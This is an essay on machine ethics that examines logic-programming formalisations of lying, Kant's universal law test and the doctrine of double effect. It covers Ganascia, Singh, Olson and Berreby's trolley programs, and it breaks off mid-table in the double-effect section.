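
You do an action A if A answers the question and the program cannot derive that A is unjust. One constraint prevents you from doing two different things at once, and another requires you to give the murderer some answer.

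Whether an act is just depends on its worst consequence:

`just(A) ← worst(A, C), worst(B, D), worse(D, C), not unjust(A)`
`unjust(A) ← worst(A, C), worst(B, D), worse(C, D), not just(A)`

Here `worst(A, C)` means C is the worst consequence of A. An act can count as just if another act's worst consequence is worse, and as unjust if another act's worst consequence is less bad.

The modeller specifies the consequences of each act. Every act is also a consequence of itself, so a lie can count as bad even if nothing else follows from it. In the example, telling the truth leads to murder, which is its worst consequence, while the worst consequence of lying is the lie itself.

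Finally, the modeller supplies values:

`worse(lie, A) ← not better(lie, A)`
`worse(murder, A) ← not better(murder, A)`

According to Ganascia, these lines mean that lying and murder are both bad. Taken literally, they are much stronger, because they make each act worse than everything it is not known to be better than. Since no line compares the two, the program derives that each is worse than the other.

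Each answer to the murderer now meets the conditions for being just and also those for being unjust. The "not" at the end of each rule lets it have only one of the two labels, as with `truth` and `lie` in the three-line program. This leaves four combinations:

| Telling the truth | Lying | What you do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just | Just | Both | Rejected, because you can give only one answer |
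| Just | Unjust | Tell the truth | Answer set |
| Unjust | Just | Lie | Answer set |
| Unjust | Unjust | Neither | Rejected, because you have to answer |

Ganascia's full program contains more people and acts, and so has more answer sets, but the agent still tells the truth in half of them and lies in the other half. This even split is not a probability, but a result of the rules being consistent with either choice and giving no reason to prefer one.

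Ganascia breaks the tie by adding the line `better(lie, murder)`. The program can then no longer derive that the lie is worse than the murder, so telling the truth cannot count as just, and every remaining answer set contains the lie. Adding one fact has made the program withdraw a conclusion, but Ganascia points out that no general principle supports that fact. He leaves such values to the agent's culture, social environment or personal commitments.

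The rules as printed give no solution when both options are fine, although they give two when both are terrible. Suppose a tourist asks you for directions and you could answer truthfully in English or in French. Neither answer is worse than anything else, so neither can count as unjust. The program therefore derives both acts, which violates the constraint against doing two things at once, and no answer set remains.

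Comparing worst consequences also ignores how many bad consequences an act has and how likely they are, unless the modeller represents these differences as separate consequences and ranks them. The program contains little of Aristotle's ethics, since no rule mentions character or virtue. *Simulation des raisonnements éthiques par logiques non-monotones* (Larroque, 2014) presents a version of the program as a model of consequentialism, which seems a better name for it.

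### Kant and the right to lie

In a 1797 pamphlet, Constant argued that an absolute duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. Duties correspond to rights, he said, so we owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Kant replied the same year in an essay on a supposed right to lie from philanthropy. He held that even if a lie does not wrong the murderer, it always wrongs humanity in general, because it weakens trust in statements and in the contracts that depend on them. Edwards (2008), in *Truthiness and Consequences in the Public Use of Reason*, criticises Kant's particular argument against Constant but still draws on the essay for a defence against cynical political lies.

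Ganascia's second program keeps the part of Kant's argument about trust. It removes `just`, `unjust` and `worse`, which all depend on a theory of what is good. You may act on any maxim, meaning any personal rule of conduct, as long as everybody could adopt it. In simplified form, where S is either `truth` or `lie`:

1. `maxim(P, S) ← maxim(I, S)`. If I adopt a maxim, so does every person P.
2. `untrusted(P) ← maxim(P, lie)`. I cannot trust someone whose maxim is to lie.
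3. `trusted(P) ← not untrusted(P)`. I trust everyone else.
4. `possible_society ← trusted(P)`. A society is possible if I can trust at least one person in it.
5. `← not possible_society`. The society has to be possible.

If I adopt the maxim of lying, the first rule implies that everyone adopts it, and the second implies that I can trust nobody. The last rule rejects this result. If I adopt the maxim of telling the truth, I can trust everyone. Since I still have to answer the murderer and cannot adopt both maxims, I tell him the truth in every remaining answer set.

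Ganascia's conference paper twice gives the fourth rule as `ideal_world ← not trust(P)`, which makes the world ideal if there is someone I cannot trust. With that rule, universal honesty would fail the test, universal lying would pass it, and I would have to lie to the murderer, which is the reverse of what he describes. The rule is probably a slip in writing up the code, since Ganascia tested his programs on a solver and reports that this one requires the truth. Larroque, who refers readers to Ganascia's journal article for source code, gives the version in the list above, where society depends on trusting someone.

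The program allows for individual liars. Ganascia adds a rule that Peter lies if he knows that the truth could lead to a murder. I then stop trusting Peter but can trust everyone else, so society remains possible. In Ganascia's reading, Kant's test requires that I not accept a right to lie as a moral law, but it doesn't require that nobody ever lies.

Peter's rule also reveals a weakness in the program. If we delete the first rule and give Peter's maxim to everybody, each person lies if the truth would lead to a murder. I am the only person in that position in the story, so only I become untrusted, and the lie passes the test. The program therefore forbids lying to the murderer only because it generalises the maxim "lie when asked" and not "lie when the truth would lead to a murder". Nothing in the program determines which of these is my maxim, a familiar problem for anyone who formalises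 Kant.

Ganascia hoped to turn the trust requirement into a general condition on ethical systems. A set of maxims would be acceptable if one could prove it consistent with that requirement, so that it always allowed at least one decision. He suggested checking for local stratification, which roughly means that no statement depends on its own negation. Without constraints, a set of ordinary rules with this property has exactly one answer set. The first program lacks the property because `just` depends on `not unjust` and `unjust` depends on `not just`.

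### Constant and the undeserving hearer

The third program has to represent both the speaker and the hearer, because Constant's exception depends on who is asking. Its main rules, again simplified, are:

`principle(tell(H, truth)) ← not undeserving(H)`
`principle(tell(H, lie)) ← undeserving(H)`
`undeserving(H) ← worst(tell(H, truth), C), worse(C, tell(H, lie))`

In Ganascia's model, the agent tells the hearer the truth unless the program can derive that the hearer does not deserve it. The hearer does not deserve the truth if the worst consequence of telling it is worse than lying. Larroque explains the rule in much the same way in the slides for his paper.

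The word "deserve" is a little misleading, because the rule does not depend on the hearer's character or intentions. If an innocent child asks where your friend is and will repeat the answer to the murderer, the child does not "deserve" the truth either. This result fits Constant's claim that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

When the murderer is at the door, the worst consequence of telling the truth is murder. The program derives that murder is worse than lying, so the murderer does not deserve the truth and every answer set contains the lie. Ganascia notes that nobody has explicitly stated that lying is better than denouncing someone. Larroque repeats the point and explains that the program needs no such ranking because it treats the murderer as undeserving of the truth.

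### Does the third program need a ranking?

As Ganascia says, no line directly compares lying with murder or betrayal, but the rule for undeserving hearers depends on `worse`. The program derives "murder is worse than lying" from a line in the first program's values, which makes murder worse than anything it is not known to be better than. If we delete that line, the program can no longer derive that the murderer is undeserving, and it concludes that you tell him the truth.

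The same values produced a tie in the first program because they make lying worse than murder as well as murder worse than lying. The third program avoids the tie by checking only whether murder is worse than lying.

We can see how much depends on this by reversing the default. Suppose you lie to everyone unless they deserve the truth, and a hearer deserves it if lying is worse than the worst consequence of telling the truth:

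`deserving(H) ← worst(tell(H, truth), C), worse(tell(H, lie), C)`

The same facts and values also lead to the opposite answer. By those values, lying is worse than murder, so the murderer deserves the truth and you tell him where your friend is.

One could defend the original direction as a faithful model of Constant. He took truthfulness as the general rule and harm to others as what defeats it, so the program ought to look for harm. The trouble is that it accepts almost any harm. Suppose a friend asks whether you like his singing, the truth would hurt his feelings, and the modeller admits that hurting people is bad in the same way as lying and murder:

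`worse(hurt, A) ← not better(hurt, A)`

The program derives that hurting him is worse than lying to him, so he does not deserve the truth and you have to lie. To prevent this, the modeller has to add that hurting someone's feelings is better than lying, which is the kind of explicit ranking the program was supposed to avoid. The program can handle a single serious harm without such a ranking, but it needs one if it also has to handle small harms.

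### Do we have to write every exception in advance?

Bonnemains and colleagues object to rules with exceptions on the ground that somebody has to write every exception in advance. The objection clearly applies to some models. Larroque gives a version of the story in Reiter's default logic in which you do not lie to x unless x is a danger to your friend John:

`question(x) : ¬danger(x, John) / ¬lie(x)`

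The prerequisite comes before the colon, the justification after it, and the conclusion after the slash. The rule works only if somebody has already identified the dangerous visitors. Larroque considers replacing "x is a danger to John" with "John is dead", which would be easier to check. But John is still alive when the killer asks the question, so the exception doesn't apply and you give him away.

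Ganascia's program for Constant handles this better because it contains one general exception, for truths whose consequences are worse than a lie, instead of a list of dangerous people or permitted lies. The exception covers cases the programmer never thought of, such as the child who repeats what you say, as long as the program has information about what will happen.

That condition is demanding, because somebody still has to write down that telling the child leads to murder and that murder is worse than lying. Larroque likewise concludes that the designer of each of the three programs must supply both the causal knowledge and the ethical rules, either as an order of preference or as exceptions such as Constant's. Ganascia can reply that general knowledge about consequences is easier to write than a list of every exception, and is also useful for other decisions. This seems a fair reply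 to the objection as stated, but the programmer still has to anticipate what matters.

### From verdicts to agents

Ganascia also had practical agents in mind. In 2007 he described software assistants, called elves, that managed people's diaries and travel. One of them telephoned its owner at three in the morning to report that his ten o'clock flight would be late. Ganascia wanted more discreet assistants and saw that their duty to tell the truth would conflict with their duty to protect their owners' privacy.

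*An Agent-Based Formalization for Resolving Ethical Conflicts* (in Konieczny and Meyer, 2012, *Workshop on Belief change, Non-monotonic reasoning and Conflict Resolution*) presents Ganascia's next model. It uses the belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework, a common way to program agents. An agent's beliefs describe its situation, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the actions it plans. Ganascia extends the beliefs with values, which rank one thing as worse than another, and with rules about consequences.

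Rules of behaviour have the form `desires | beliefs ⇒ intention`. If the agent wants to answer and believes that somebody has asked a question, two such rules apply:

`{answer} | {asked} ⇒ lie`
`{answer} | {asked} ⇒ ¬lie`

Here `¬lie` means telling the truth. A consequence rule, `{¬lie} → murdered`, states that somebody dies if the agent tells the truth. The agent then reaches a decision in three steps:

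1. It collects everything that the rules suggest, which gives {lie, ¬lie, murdered}. This set is inconsistent.
2. It finds the largest consistent subsets, {lie} and {¬lie, murdered}.
3. It compares the subsets by their worst members, using its values, and keeps the least bad.

The second step resembles van Fraassen's way of grouping duties. The third step takes over the principle of the first 2007 program.

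If the agent's only value is that lying is worse than not lying, it tells the truth and somebody dies. Ganascia reports that if we add that a murder is worse than no murder, the agent can no longer choose between the two subsets. By his definitions, however, the agent still tells the truth unless we also state that lying prevents the murder. Once we add that a murder is worse than a lie, the agent lies. So this model needs the explicit ranking that Ganascia said the program for Constant could do without.

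His other example is a dinner where you should not eat with your fingers, you should eat crab if your host serves it, and you cannot eat crab without using your fingers. In one consistent subset, you eat the crab with your fingers, and in the other you leave it and hurt your host. If eating with your fingers is the only thing listed as bad, you leave the crab. If hurting your host is worse, you eat the crab. Ganascia then replaces the rule about fingers with a personal commitment, perhaps religious, not to eat crab. If breaking that commitment is worse than hurting your host, you leave the crab. The conflict has the same structure in both cases, so the values alone change the result.

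Ganascia argues that a simple priority between rules could not achieve the same result. One rule of behaviour makes lying an option, but no moral rule permits it, so there is no permission to prioritise. Lying prevails only because the alternative contains something worse. This is his best answer to the objection about writing exceptions in advance, since nobody has written an exception for this case.

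He also proves that each of the consistent subsets satisfies several theorems of standard deontic logic if we replace "it ought to be that" with "the agent intends that". For example, the agent never intends a contradiction, and it intends two things together exactly when it intends each of them. The proof applies to the subsets before the agent compares them by value, so it covers the subset that contains the murder as well as the other one. It therefore shows that the agent's plans are consistent, but not that they are good.

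Ganascia treats intentions as obligations. He expects this to surprise philosophers, and defends it by saying that a robot has to carry out its intentions. A more serious problem is that, by his definition, an agent intends every consequence of what it intends. An agent that tells the truth to the murderer at the door therefore intends the murder. Kant would have rejected that description, and the doctrine of double effect cannot be stated if every foreseen harm counts as intended.

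By 2015 Ganascia was presenting answer set programming and BDI agents as alternative ways to build an ethical reasoner. He argued that ethical reasoning must be non-monotonic and, at least for a consequentialist, must consider the known consequences of actions.

### Two lies about Ramon Gris

All of these models assume that the speaker knows the facts, so a lie is always false and always sends the murderer to the wrong place. Kant meant his example of the friend who slips out unnoticed to challenge this assumption. In *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025) took up a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Falangists want Pablo Ibbieta to reveal where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Pablo thinks Ramon is staying with his family, but Ramon is hiding in the cemetery.

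Pablo lies twice. He first says that Ramon is in Madrid, which is false and keeps Ramon safe. Under more pressure, he says that Ramon is in the cemetery, which he believes is also false. But Ramon is there, and the Falangists find and kill him.

To represent the second lie, Icard and colleagues give their program separate information about what Pablo believes and what is true. They call a statement dishonest if the speaker believes it is false, whether or not it is. They also record separately whether the speaker means well and whether the outcome is good. Both of Pablo's lies are dishonest and well meant, but the first is false and helpful, while the second is true and harmful.

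They then judge each lie by five sets of moral rules. Two are versions of what they call principialism, a form of deontological ethics that allows exceptions and resembles Constant's view.

| Moral rules | First lie (Madrid) | Second lie (cemetery) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological, with no exceptions | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Principialist: one may lie to hearers who do not deserve the truth | Permissible | Permissible |
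| Principialist: as above, but only if lying turns out better than honesty | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Consequentialist: judge each lie separately | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Consequentialist: add up the actual consequences of both lies | Impermissible | Impermissible |

Ganascia's 2007 program for Constant treated a hearer as undeserving of the truth if the truth would have bad consequences. The two principialist versions separate whether the hearer deserves the truth from what the consequences would be. In both, the Falangists are undeserving because they are hostile, and the second version also requires a comparison of consequences. The versions give different results for Pablo's lie that Ramon was in the cemetery, which got Ramon killed. If Pablo had said what he believed, that Ramon was at his family's house, the Falangists would have gone to the wrong place and Ramon would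 have lived.

The comparison is useful because the modeller must decide whether to judge Pablo by what he believed or by what happened. The program is not entirely clear on this point. Icard and colleagues describe the first consequentialist version as using the utility that Pablo expects, but it condemns the second lie because Ramon dies, which Pablo did not expect. If the program used his expectations, the cemetery should have seemed as safe an answer as Madrid, and both lies should have been permissible.

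## Can Kant's universal law test be written as a formula?

Ganascia's program for Kant's test rejects a maxim if an agent could trust nobody once everyone adopted it. This criterion rules out lying but gives no reason to rule out murder, although Kant meant his test to cover every maxim. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to be a universal law. This rule, called the formula of universal law, is his first formulation of the categorical imperative, which he considered the supreme principle of morality.

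A maxim is the principle you understand yourself to be acting on. The philosopher Onora O'Neill divides it into an act, the circumstances of the act, and your purpose. A standard example of a bad maxim has all three parts: "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money."

Elijah Millgram describes how recent Kantians turned the formula into a procedure. You first identify the maxim, then imagine a world in which everyone acts on it, and ask whether you could consistently will to act on it there. Wright (2018) explains in *Rightful Machines* that the false promise fails in two ways in such a world. The lender would not believe you, so you would not get the money, and promises of this kind would become inconceivable.

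The test attracts logicians because it seems to require only finding a contradiction, which programs do well. Ganascia's other programs need someone to rank murder against lying first, but this test does not. Singh (2022) adds in *Automated Kantian Ethics* that a consequentialist program needs information about the world before and after each act, and more of it as the act affects more people. The form of a maxim doesn't depend on how many people it affects.

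### What a Kantian machine would have to compute

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considered three views of how the categorical imperative works. The simplest is mere consistency, in which a program deduces what to do from the maxim and the facts. This test risks forbidding almost nothing. "Everyone who is short of cash makes false promises" is a consistent sentence, and it contradicts your plan to make a false promise only if we add rules about how promises work.

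On the second view, those rules come from commonsense reasoning and non-monotonic logic, because most of what we know about promises has exceptions. On the third, moral deliberation is like belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs when new information conflicts with it. You would accept a new maxim if it fits with the others you hold. One worry is that good maxims might not fit with the ones held by someone who starts with bad ones.

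According to Singh, Powers saw a technical obstacle in automating a non-monotonic logic and a philosophical one in defining the categorical imperative. He also recognised that someone would have to decide which circumstances belong in a maxim. In the reprint, *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), Powers asks only for a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation" and suggests that many humans may do no better.

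Powers did not write out a formal system, so Bentzen and Lindner (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, described formalising the first formulation as still an open problem.

### Singh's definitions and what the theorem prover checks

Singh added the formula of universal law as an axiom to Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic, using a version that other researchers had already written for the theorem prover Isabelle. A maxim M is a triple (C, A, G) of circumstances, act and goal. For an agent s, the main definitions are:

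- **Willing:** s wills M if, in every world where C holds, s does A.
- **Effective:** M is effective for s if G is true exactly when s wills M.
- **Not universalizable:** M is not universalizable if it is not effective for s whenever everyone wills it.
- **The axiom:** if M is well formed and not universalizable, it is prohibited.

These definitions follow the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who held that a maxim fails if it defeats its own purpose when everyone acts on it. This matters for acts that do not depend on a convention, such as a mother killing her crying children to get some sleep. Killing would still be possible if every mother did this, so the universal version is conceivable. But it defeats her purpose, because she has to be alive to sleep and her own mother might have killed her as a baby.

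A maxim is well-formed if its circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. This excludes maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Singh found that the logic becomes inconsistent if the axiom also applies to such maxims, a problem that the philosophical literature had not discussed.

Isabelle constructs proofs from the definitions, and its companion tool Nitpick looks for small models. Nitpick found a model in which the original logic holds but the new axiom does not, so the axiom does not follow from it. Nitpick found another in which all the axioms hold, so they are consistent. Singh reports proofs that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. The intended argument is that a liar needs somebody to believe the lie, but nobody believes a statement if everyone lies about it. Someone telling a joke only wants to amuse, so they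 do not need to be believed.

The printed proofs do not follow this argument. The proof about lying uses the assumptions that the maxim is well formed and that its circumstances hold, but never the definition of a lie or the assumption about trust, so it would work equally well for a maxim of helping your neighbour.

The formal definition of "well formed" causes the problem because it requires `C → G` and `C → A(s)` to be false in every world. In classical logic, "if C then G" is false only when C is true and G is false. A maxim is therefore well formed only if, in every world, the circumstances hold, the agent does not act and the goal is not achieved. Since there is then no world in which everyone acts on the maxim, it is trivially true that the maxim fails in every such world. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim, including those about jokes. The separate proof that jokes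 are permissible can succeed only if its assumptions are inconsistent with the axiom.

Singh probably meant that the act or the goal does not *always* follow from the circumstances. If we require only that each conditional be false in at least one world, the argument about lying works as intended. To prove that a joke is permissible, we must also add that maxims which pass the test are permitted, because the axiom covers only those that fail. Somebody would then need to check the new system for consistency.

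The same problem affects Singh's tests, which compare the system with the unmodified logic and with Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation. The unmodified logic passes none of the eight tests, Kroy's formalisation passes two and Singh's system passes all of them. But Singh chose the tests and used them to revise the system, and some check only whether a system can prohibit certain acts, which is easy for one that prohibits too much.

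Another test requires that obligations never contradict each other. This matches Kant's view that duties cannot really conflict, but it means that the logic cannot represent your incompatible promises to Jones and Smith as two duties.

### A logic with purposes and causes

In April 2026, Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, proposed a different system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. It has variables for agents, actions and other objects, and these main operators:

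| Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `Does(a, b)` | Agent a does action b |
| `Causes(p, q)` | Doing or omitting the action in p causes q |
| `Wills(a, q)` | Agent a wills that q be true |
| `For(p, q)` | The maxim of doing p in order to achieve q |
| `Perm`, `Imp`, `Obl` | The maxim is permissible, impermissible or obligatory |

The deontic operators apply to a whole maxim, so the same act can receive different verdicts depending on its purpose. In Olson's example, a surgeon cuts a willing patient with a knife to save her life, and somebody else cuts a rival to get the rival's job. The surgeon's maxim still works if everyone adopts it, but the other person's does not.

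Three rules describe a rational will. If you will something, you do not will its opposite. You also will whatever follows from what you will. You have to be alive to will anything. Under a further rule, acting on a maxim implies that your action causes your purpose, since otherwise it would make no sense to act for that purpose.

To turn a maxim into a universal law, Olson replaces names with variables. The agent's name and any names in the purpose become "everyone" or "everything", and other names in the act become "someone" or "something". Suppose Karli plans to make a false promise to Jan to get money for travelling. Her maxim M is:

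`For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))`

The universal law, UL(M), is then:

`∀a (Wills(a, HasTravelMoney(a)) → ∃b Does(a, falsePromise(b)))`

Here ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", so the formula means that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. M is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from the known facts, `Wills(karli, UL(M))` and `Wills(karli, M)`. Olson also treats a maxim as impermissible if the system cannot prove it permissible.

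### Karli's false promise, step by step

The proof needs three facts. Someone besides Karli wills to have travel money. A promise to repay gets you the money only if the other person believes it. And people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. Then:

1. Karli wills the universal law, that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise.
2. Someone else does will to have travel money, so Karli wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
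3. Nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
4. Promises therefore do not get anyone money, and Karli wills that her own promise will not cause her to have it.
5. Karli also wills to act on her maxim in that world.
6. Acting on the maxim implies that the action causes its purpose, so Karli wills that her promise will cause her to have the money.
7. Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

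The proof is valid, but it doesn't need the universal law. Karli's maxim already includes her false promise to Jan. By the third fact, this single false promise stops everyone believing promises, so steps 3 to 7 follow even if nobody else lies. If the facts include one false promise by a stranger, even an honest promise to repay a loan fails the test.

Olson acknowledges part of this problem, citing Powers's point that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most". If people stopped believing promises only when most of them were false, Karli's lie alone would do little harm, and the harm would again come from the universal law. The first fact would also have to change, because one other person who wants to travel would not be enough to destroy trust.

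### Murder, never helping and the claims over earlier systems

In Olson's second example, Karli plans to murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. If everyone did this, someone else who wants the job would murder Karli, so murdering her rival would not get her a secure job. The proof assumes that such a person exists. Olson defends this assumption by saying that Karli can never be certain that no such person exists, but the proof requires that the person exists, not just that Karli can't rule it out. If Karli knew that nobody else wanted the job, this contradiction would disappear, although the murder would harm her rival just as much.

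The third example is a maxim of never helping anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But nobody can live without some help, so Karli wills a world in which she is not alive, and she has to be alive to will anything. Olson concludes that Karli must help someone. Because the system defines obligation by negating the act and keeping the purpose, the duty in the formula is, more oddly, to help someone *in order to have time for leisure*.

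One advantage Olson claims over earlier work is that the system separates two kinds of contradiction. The first concerns whether an act would achieve its purpose, as in the false promise. The second concerns what any rational will needs, as in the maxim of never helping. Kantians use this distinction to separate strict duties, such as not making false promises, from looser ones, such as helping people sometimes. Olson also regards Kroy's formalisation as closer to the Golden Rule than to Kant, because it depends on what you would want others to do to you.

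Olson claims a better account of effectiveness than Singh's, with some justification. If Karli won the lottery in some world without making any promise, Singh's definition would count the false promise as ineffective, because she would have the money without acting on the maxim. Olson avoids this by asking whether the promise causes her to have the money. But Olson leaves a full account of causation to later work, and the only general rule about causes so far is that if you do the act, the effect follows. Olson's proofs are also written out, whereas Singh's run on a theorem prover.

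### Lying only if your name is John Doe

One objection is that any maxim will pass if we describe it narrowly enough. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If everyone adopted this maxim, only people named John Doe would lie, and the rest of us could go on trusting each other.

Singh suggests replying that a name is not a morally relevant circumstance, but admits that the system doesn't define relevance. Olson instead removes circumstances from maxims. This doesn't solve the problem, because a purpose can be any statement and Karli can put the restriction there. Suppose her purpose is to be a left-handed tuba player with travel money. Replacing names with variables leaves "left-handed tuba player" in place, so the universal law applies only to people with this unusual purpose. Her maxim still fails under the given facts, because one false promise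 is enough to destroy trust. It passes once we correct that fact to allow for occasional lies.

The description of the act can also hide what matters. Olson notes that murder might pass the test if we called it destroying a collection of cells. A poor description can make a harmless maxim fail too. Singh considers a man whose maxim is to marry a man because he wants to spend his life with him. Critics say that if all men did this, sexual reproduction would stop. Kantians answer that his maxim is really to marry the man he loves, which everyone can adopt.

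A better reply is that your maxim is the principle you actually act on, so you cannot choose it to suit the test. John Doe would presumably still lie if he changed his name. Jon Mandle develops a similar idea by treating maxims as causal laws that explain a particular agent's actions. This reply works reasonably well for people, although Mandle accepts that we have limited access to our own maxims. It works less well for these programs, because whoever writes the input chooses the maxim. Ganascia's program had the same difficulty with "lie when asked" and "lie when the truth would lead to a murder".

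### Where the facts about trust come from

Another objection is that a verdict does not come from form alone if it depends on facts about promises. In Olson's system, the maxim of false promising passes the test until the fact that lying destroys trust is added, and Singh's intended argument against lying needs a similar fact. Singh replies that the necessary facts are few and uncontroversial. Olson is right that they are not moral facts, since Karli's proof contains no claim that lying is wrong or that honesty is good. This is an advantage over a program that must be given the premise that murder is worse than lying.

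But facts can be free of moral terms and still decide the verdict, as in the case of the murderer at the door. Korsgaard argues that the murderer has to hide his intentions, so you are lying to a liar. Because he assumes you don't know what he is planning, he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. Singh lists Korsgaard's assumptions about what people believe, including that the murderer believes you, but the proof that this lie is permissible uses only the assumptions that the murderer's own maxim is well formed and that he is at the door.

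Singh notes that Korsgaard does not apply the argument to a murderer who announces his intentions, and that she says you should refuse to answer him. The Gestapo in Ganascia's version of the story do little to hide who they are, and his program does not include silence as an option.

Bentzen and Lindner avoid the need for facts about trust by formalising Kant's second formulation, which forbids treating a person merely as a means. In their example, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends never to repay her. The program classifies this as impermissible because Bob's action affects Alice and his goal harms her. It reaches this result without modelling a world in which everyone lies. The modeller must instead specify whom each action and consequence affects, and whether for better or worse.

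## How can a program tell a means from a side effect?

Like Kant's second formulation, the doctrine of double effect depends on what counts as a means. To apply the doctrine to the trolley cases, a program must represent whether the five live because someone else dies or that death is only a side effect of saving them. In an early program for these cases, the programmers coded the answer by hand.

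### Labelling a killing as intentional

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya published their program in 2007. Berreby and colleagues reproduce its rules, of which these two matter most:

`end(saveMen, niKill(N)) ← turnSide, kill(N)`
`end(saveMen, iKill(N)) ← human(X), stopTrain(X), kill(N)`

The first rule covers the switch case. If the trolley turns onto the side track and N people die, the deaths count as a non-intentional killing, `niKill`. The second rule covers the footbridge. If a human being stops the trolley and N people die, the deaths count as an intentional killing, `iKill`. A constraint rejects every action that ends in `iKill`, so the program forbids the push. A preference then removes the options with worse consequences, and the program permits the switch.

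Berreby and colleagues object that the programmers have written the moral answer into the program. If somebody swapped the two labels by mistake, the program would forbid the switch and permit the push, and nothing else in it would reveal the error. They add that each new story needs a new program, and that the programmers write the link between an act and its outcome into the rules instead of having the program compute it.

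The objection is slightly unfair to the footbridge rule, which applies only when a human being stops the trolley. If you push a heavy object instead, nobody dies and the program finds no intentional killing. But the rule fits only this story, and the program could not use it to identify an intentional killing when a doctor kills one patient and uses the patient's organs to save five others. Dyoub and colleagues list three systems, ACORDA, Probabilistic EPA and QUALM, in which Pereira and his co-authors combined several logic programming methods. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) reports that Pereira and Saptawijaya came to identify a means by asking what would have happened without the harm.

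Berreby and colleagues proposed splitting the program into two parts. One describes the world without moral terms, including where the trolley is, what the switch does, and what happens when the trolley reaches a person. The other contains the doctrine of double effect, with no reference to trolleys. The program should then be able to infer whether a death is a means without the programmer specifying it.

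### Facts that start, stop and persist

The first part uses the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986 to reason about what events change. It describes the world with fluents, which are facts that can change over time, such as "the five are alive". Time passes in whole steps. Slightly simplified, with `neg(F)` for the opposite of F, the main rules are:

1. `initiates(E, F, T) ← effect(E, F), occurs(E, T)`. An event starts a fluent if the fluent is one of its effects and the event occurs.
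2. `terminates(E, F, T) ← effect(E, neg(F)), occurs(E, T)`. An event stops a fluent if the opposite is one of its effects.
3. `holds(F, T+1) ← initiates(E, F, T)`. A fluent holds one step after an event starts it.
4. `holds(F, T+1) ← holds(F, T), not clipped(F, T), not nonInertial(F)`. A fluent goes on holding unless some event stops, or "clips", it.

The fourth rule is a default rule. Without it, the modeller would have to state that moving a switch does not kill the man on the bridge, does not move the bridge, and so on for every other fact. The modeller marks the trolley's position as an exception, `nonInertial`, because a moving trolley stays on each section of track for only one step.

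Berreby and colleagues distinguish two kinds of event. An action occurs only if its preconditions hold and the agent chooses it. An automatic event needs no choice, so it occurs as soon as its preconditions hold, unless another event has priority:

`occurs(E, T) ← automatic(E), possible(E, T), not overtaken(E, T)`

Their trolley world combines the side-track and bridge cases. The trolley starts on section 0 of the main track. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one person is on section 3 of a side track, and a man stands on the bridge. The two actions are `switch`, which moves the trolley to the side track, and `push`, which moves the man from the bridge to section 2 of the main track. The automatic events are `run`, which moves the trolley forward one section, and `crash`, which kills whoever is on the trolley's section and stops the trolley. `crash` has priority over `run`.

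Neither action has a death among its direct effects, which matters because applying the doctrine involves judging whether an act is bad in itself. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) argue that models that link the switch directly to the death, including Bonnemains's version of double effect, treat moving a switch rather like shooting somebody.

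### Causing and preventing

The program next has to connect the agent's action to events several steps later. Berreby and colleagues define consequences with two rules:

`consequence(E, F) ← occurs(E, T), effect(E, F), holds(F, T+1)`
`consequence(F, E) ← occurs(E, T), holds(F, T), precondition(F, E)`

A fluent is a consequence of an event if the event produces it, and an event is a consequence of a fluent if the fluent was a precondition of the event. A third rule joins these links into chains. For example, pushing the man puts him on the track, and his being on the track is a precondition of the crash, so the crash is a consequence of the push.

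Under a simpler definition, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This definition fails in a well-known example. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken anyway, so under this definition Suzy's throw did not cause it to break. The program correctly identifies her throw as the cause by following the chain of events from the throw to the broken bottle, without considering what Billy would have done.

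Saving the five is harder to represent because it consists of a crash that never happens. No chain of actual events leads to it. Berreby and colleagues therefore say that an event E1 prevents an event E2 if three conditions hold:

- E1 stops a fluent that E2 needed, either directly or further back along the chain that would have led to E2.
- Everything else that E2 needed is in place.
- E2 does not occur.

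Under the second condition, an action does not count as preventing an event that was never going to happen. If the five had already left the track, diverting the trolley would not count as preventing a crash with them. The third condition covers the case where E2 happens anyway in another way.

### The two cases, condition by condition

The second part of the program adds the moral terms. An event is undesirable if it violates a right, as a fatal crash violates the right to life, and desirable if it results in someone enjoying a right.

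Berreby and colleagues combine the doctrine's conditions about means and intention, because they consider using something as a means equivalent to intending it. A good can consist in causing something desirable or in preventing something undesirable, and a harm can likewise take two forms, so they need four rules. The trolley cases depend on this one:

`impermissible(A) ← consequence(A, E1), prevents(E1, E2), undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2)`

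An action is impermissible if it leads to a bad event that prevents another bad event. The last condition, proportionality, compares the number of people in each event.

If you move the switch, the trolley runs along the side track and at step 4 kills the one person there. Moving the switch prevents the crash with the five because it takes the trolley off the main track. If you push the man, the trolley hits him at step 2, kills him and stops. In this case, the crash with the man prevents the crash with the five.

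| Condition | Switch | Footbridge |
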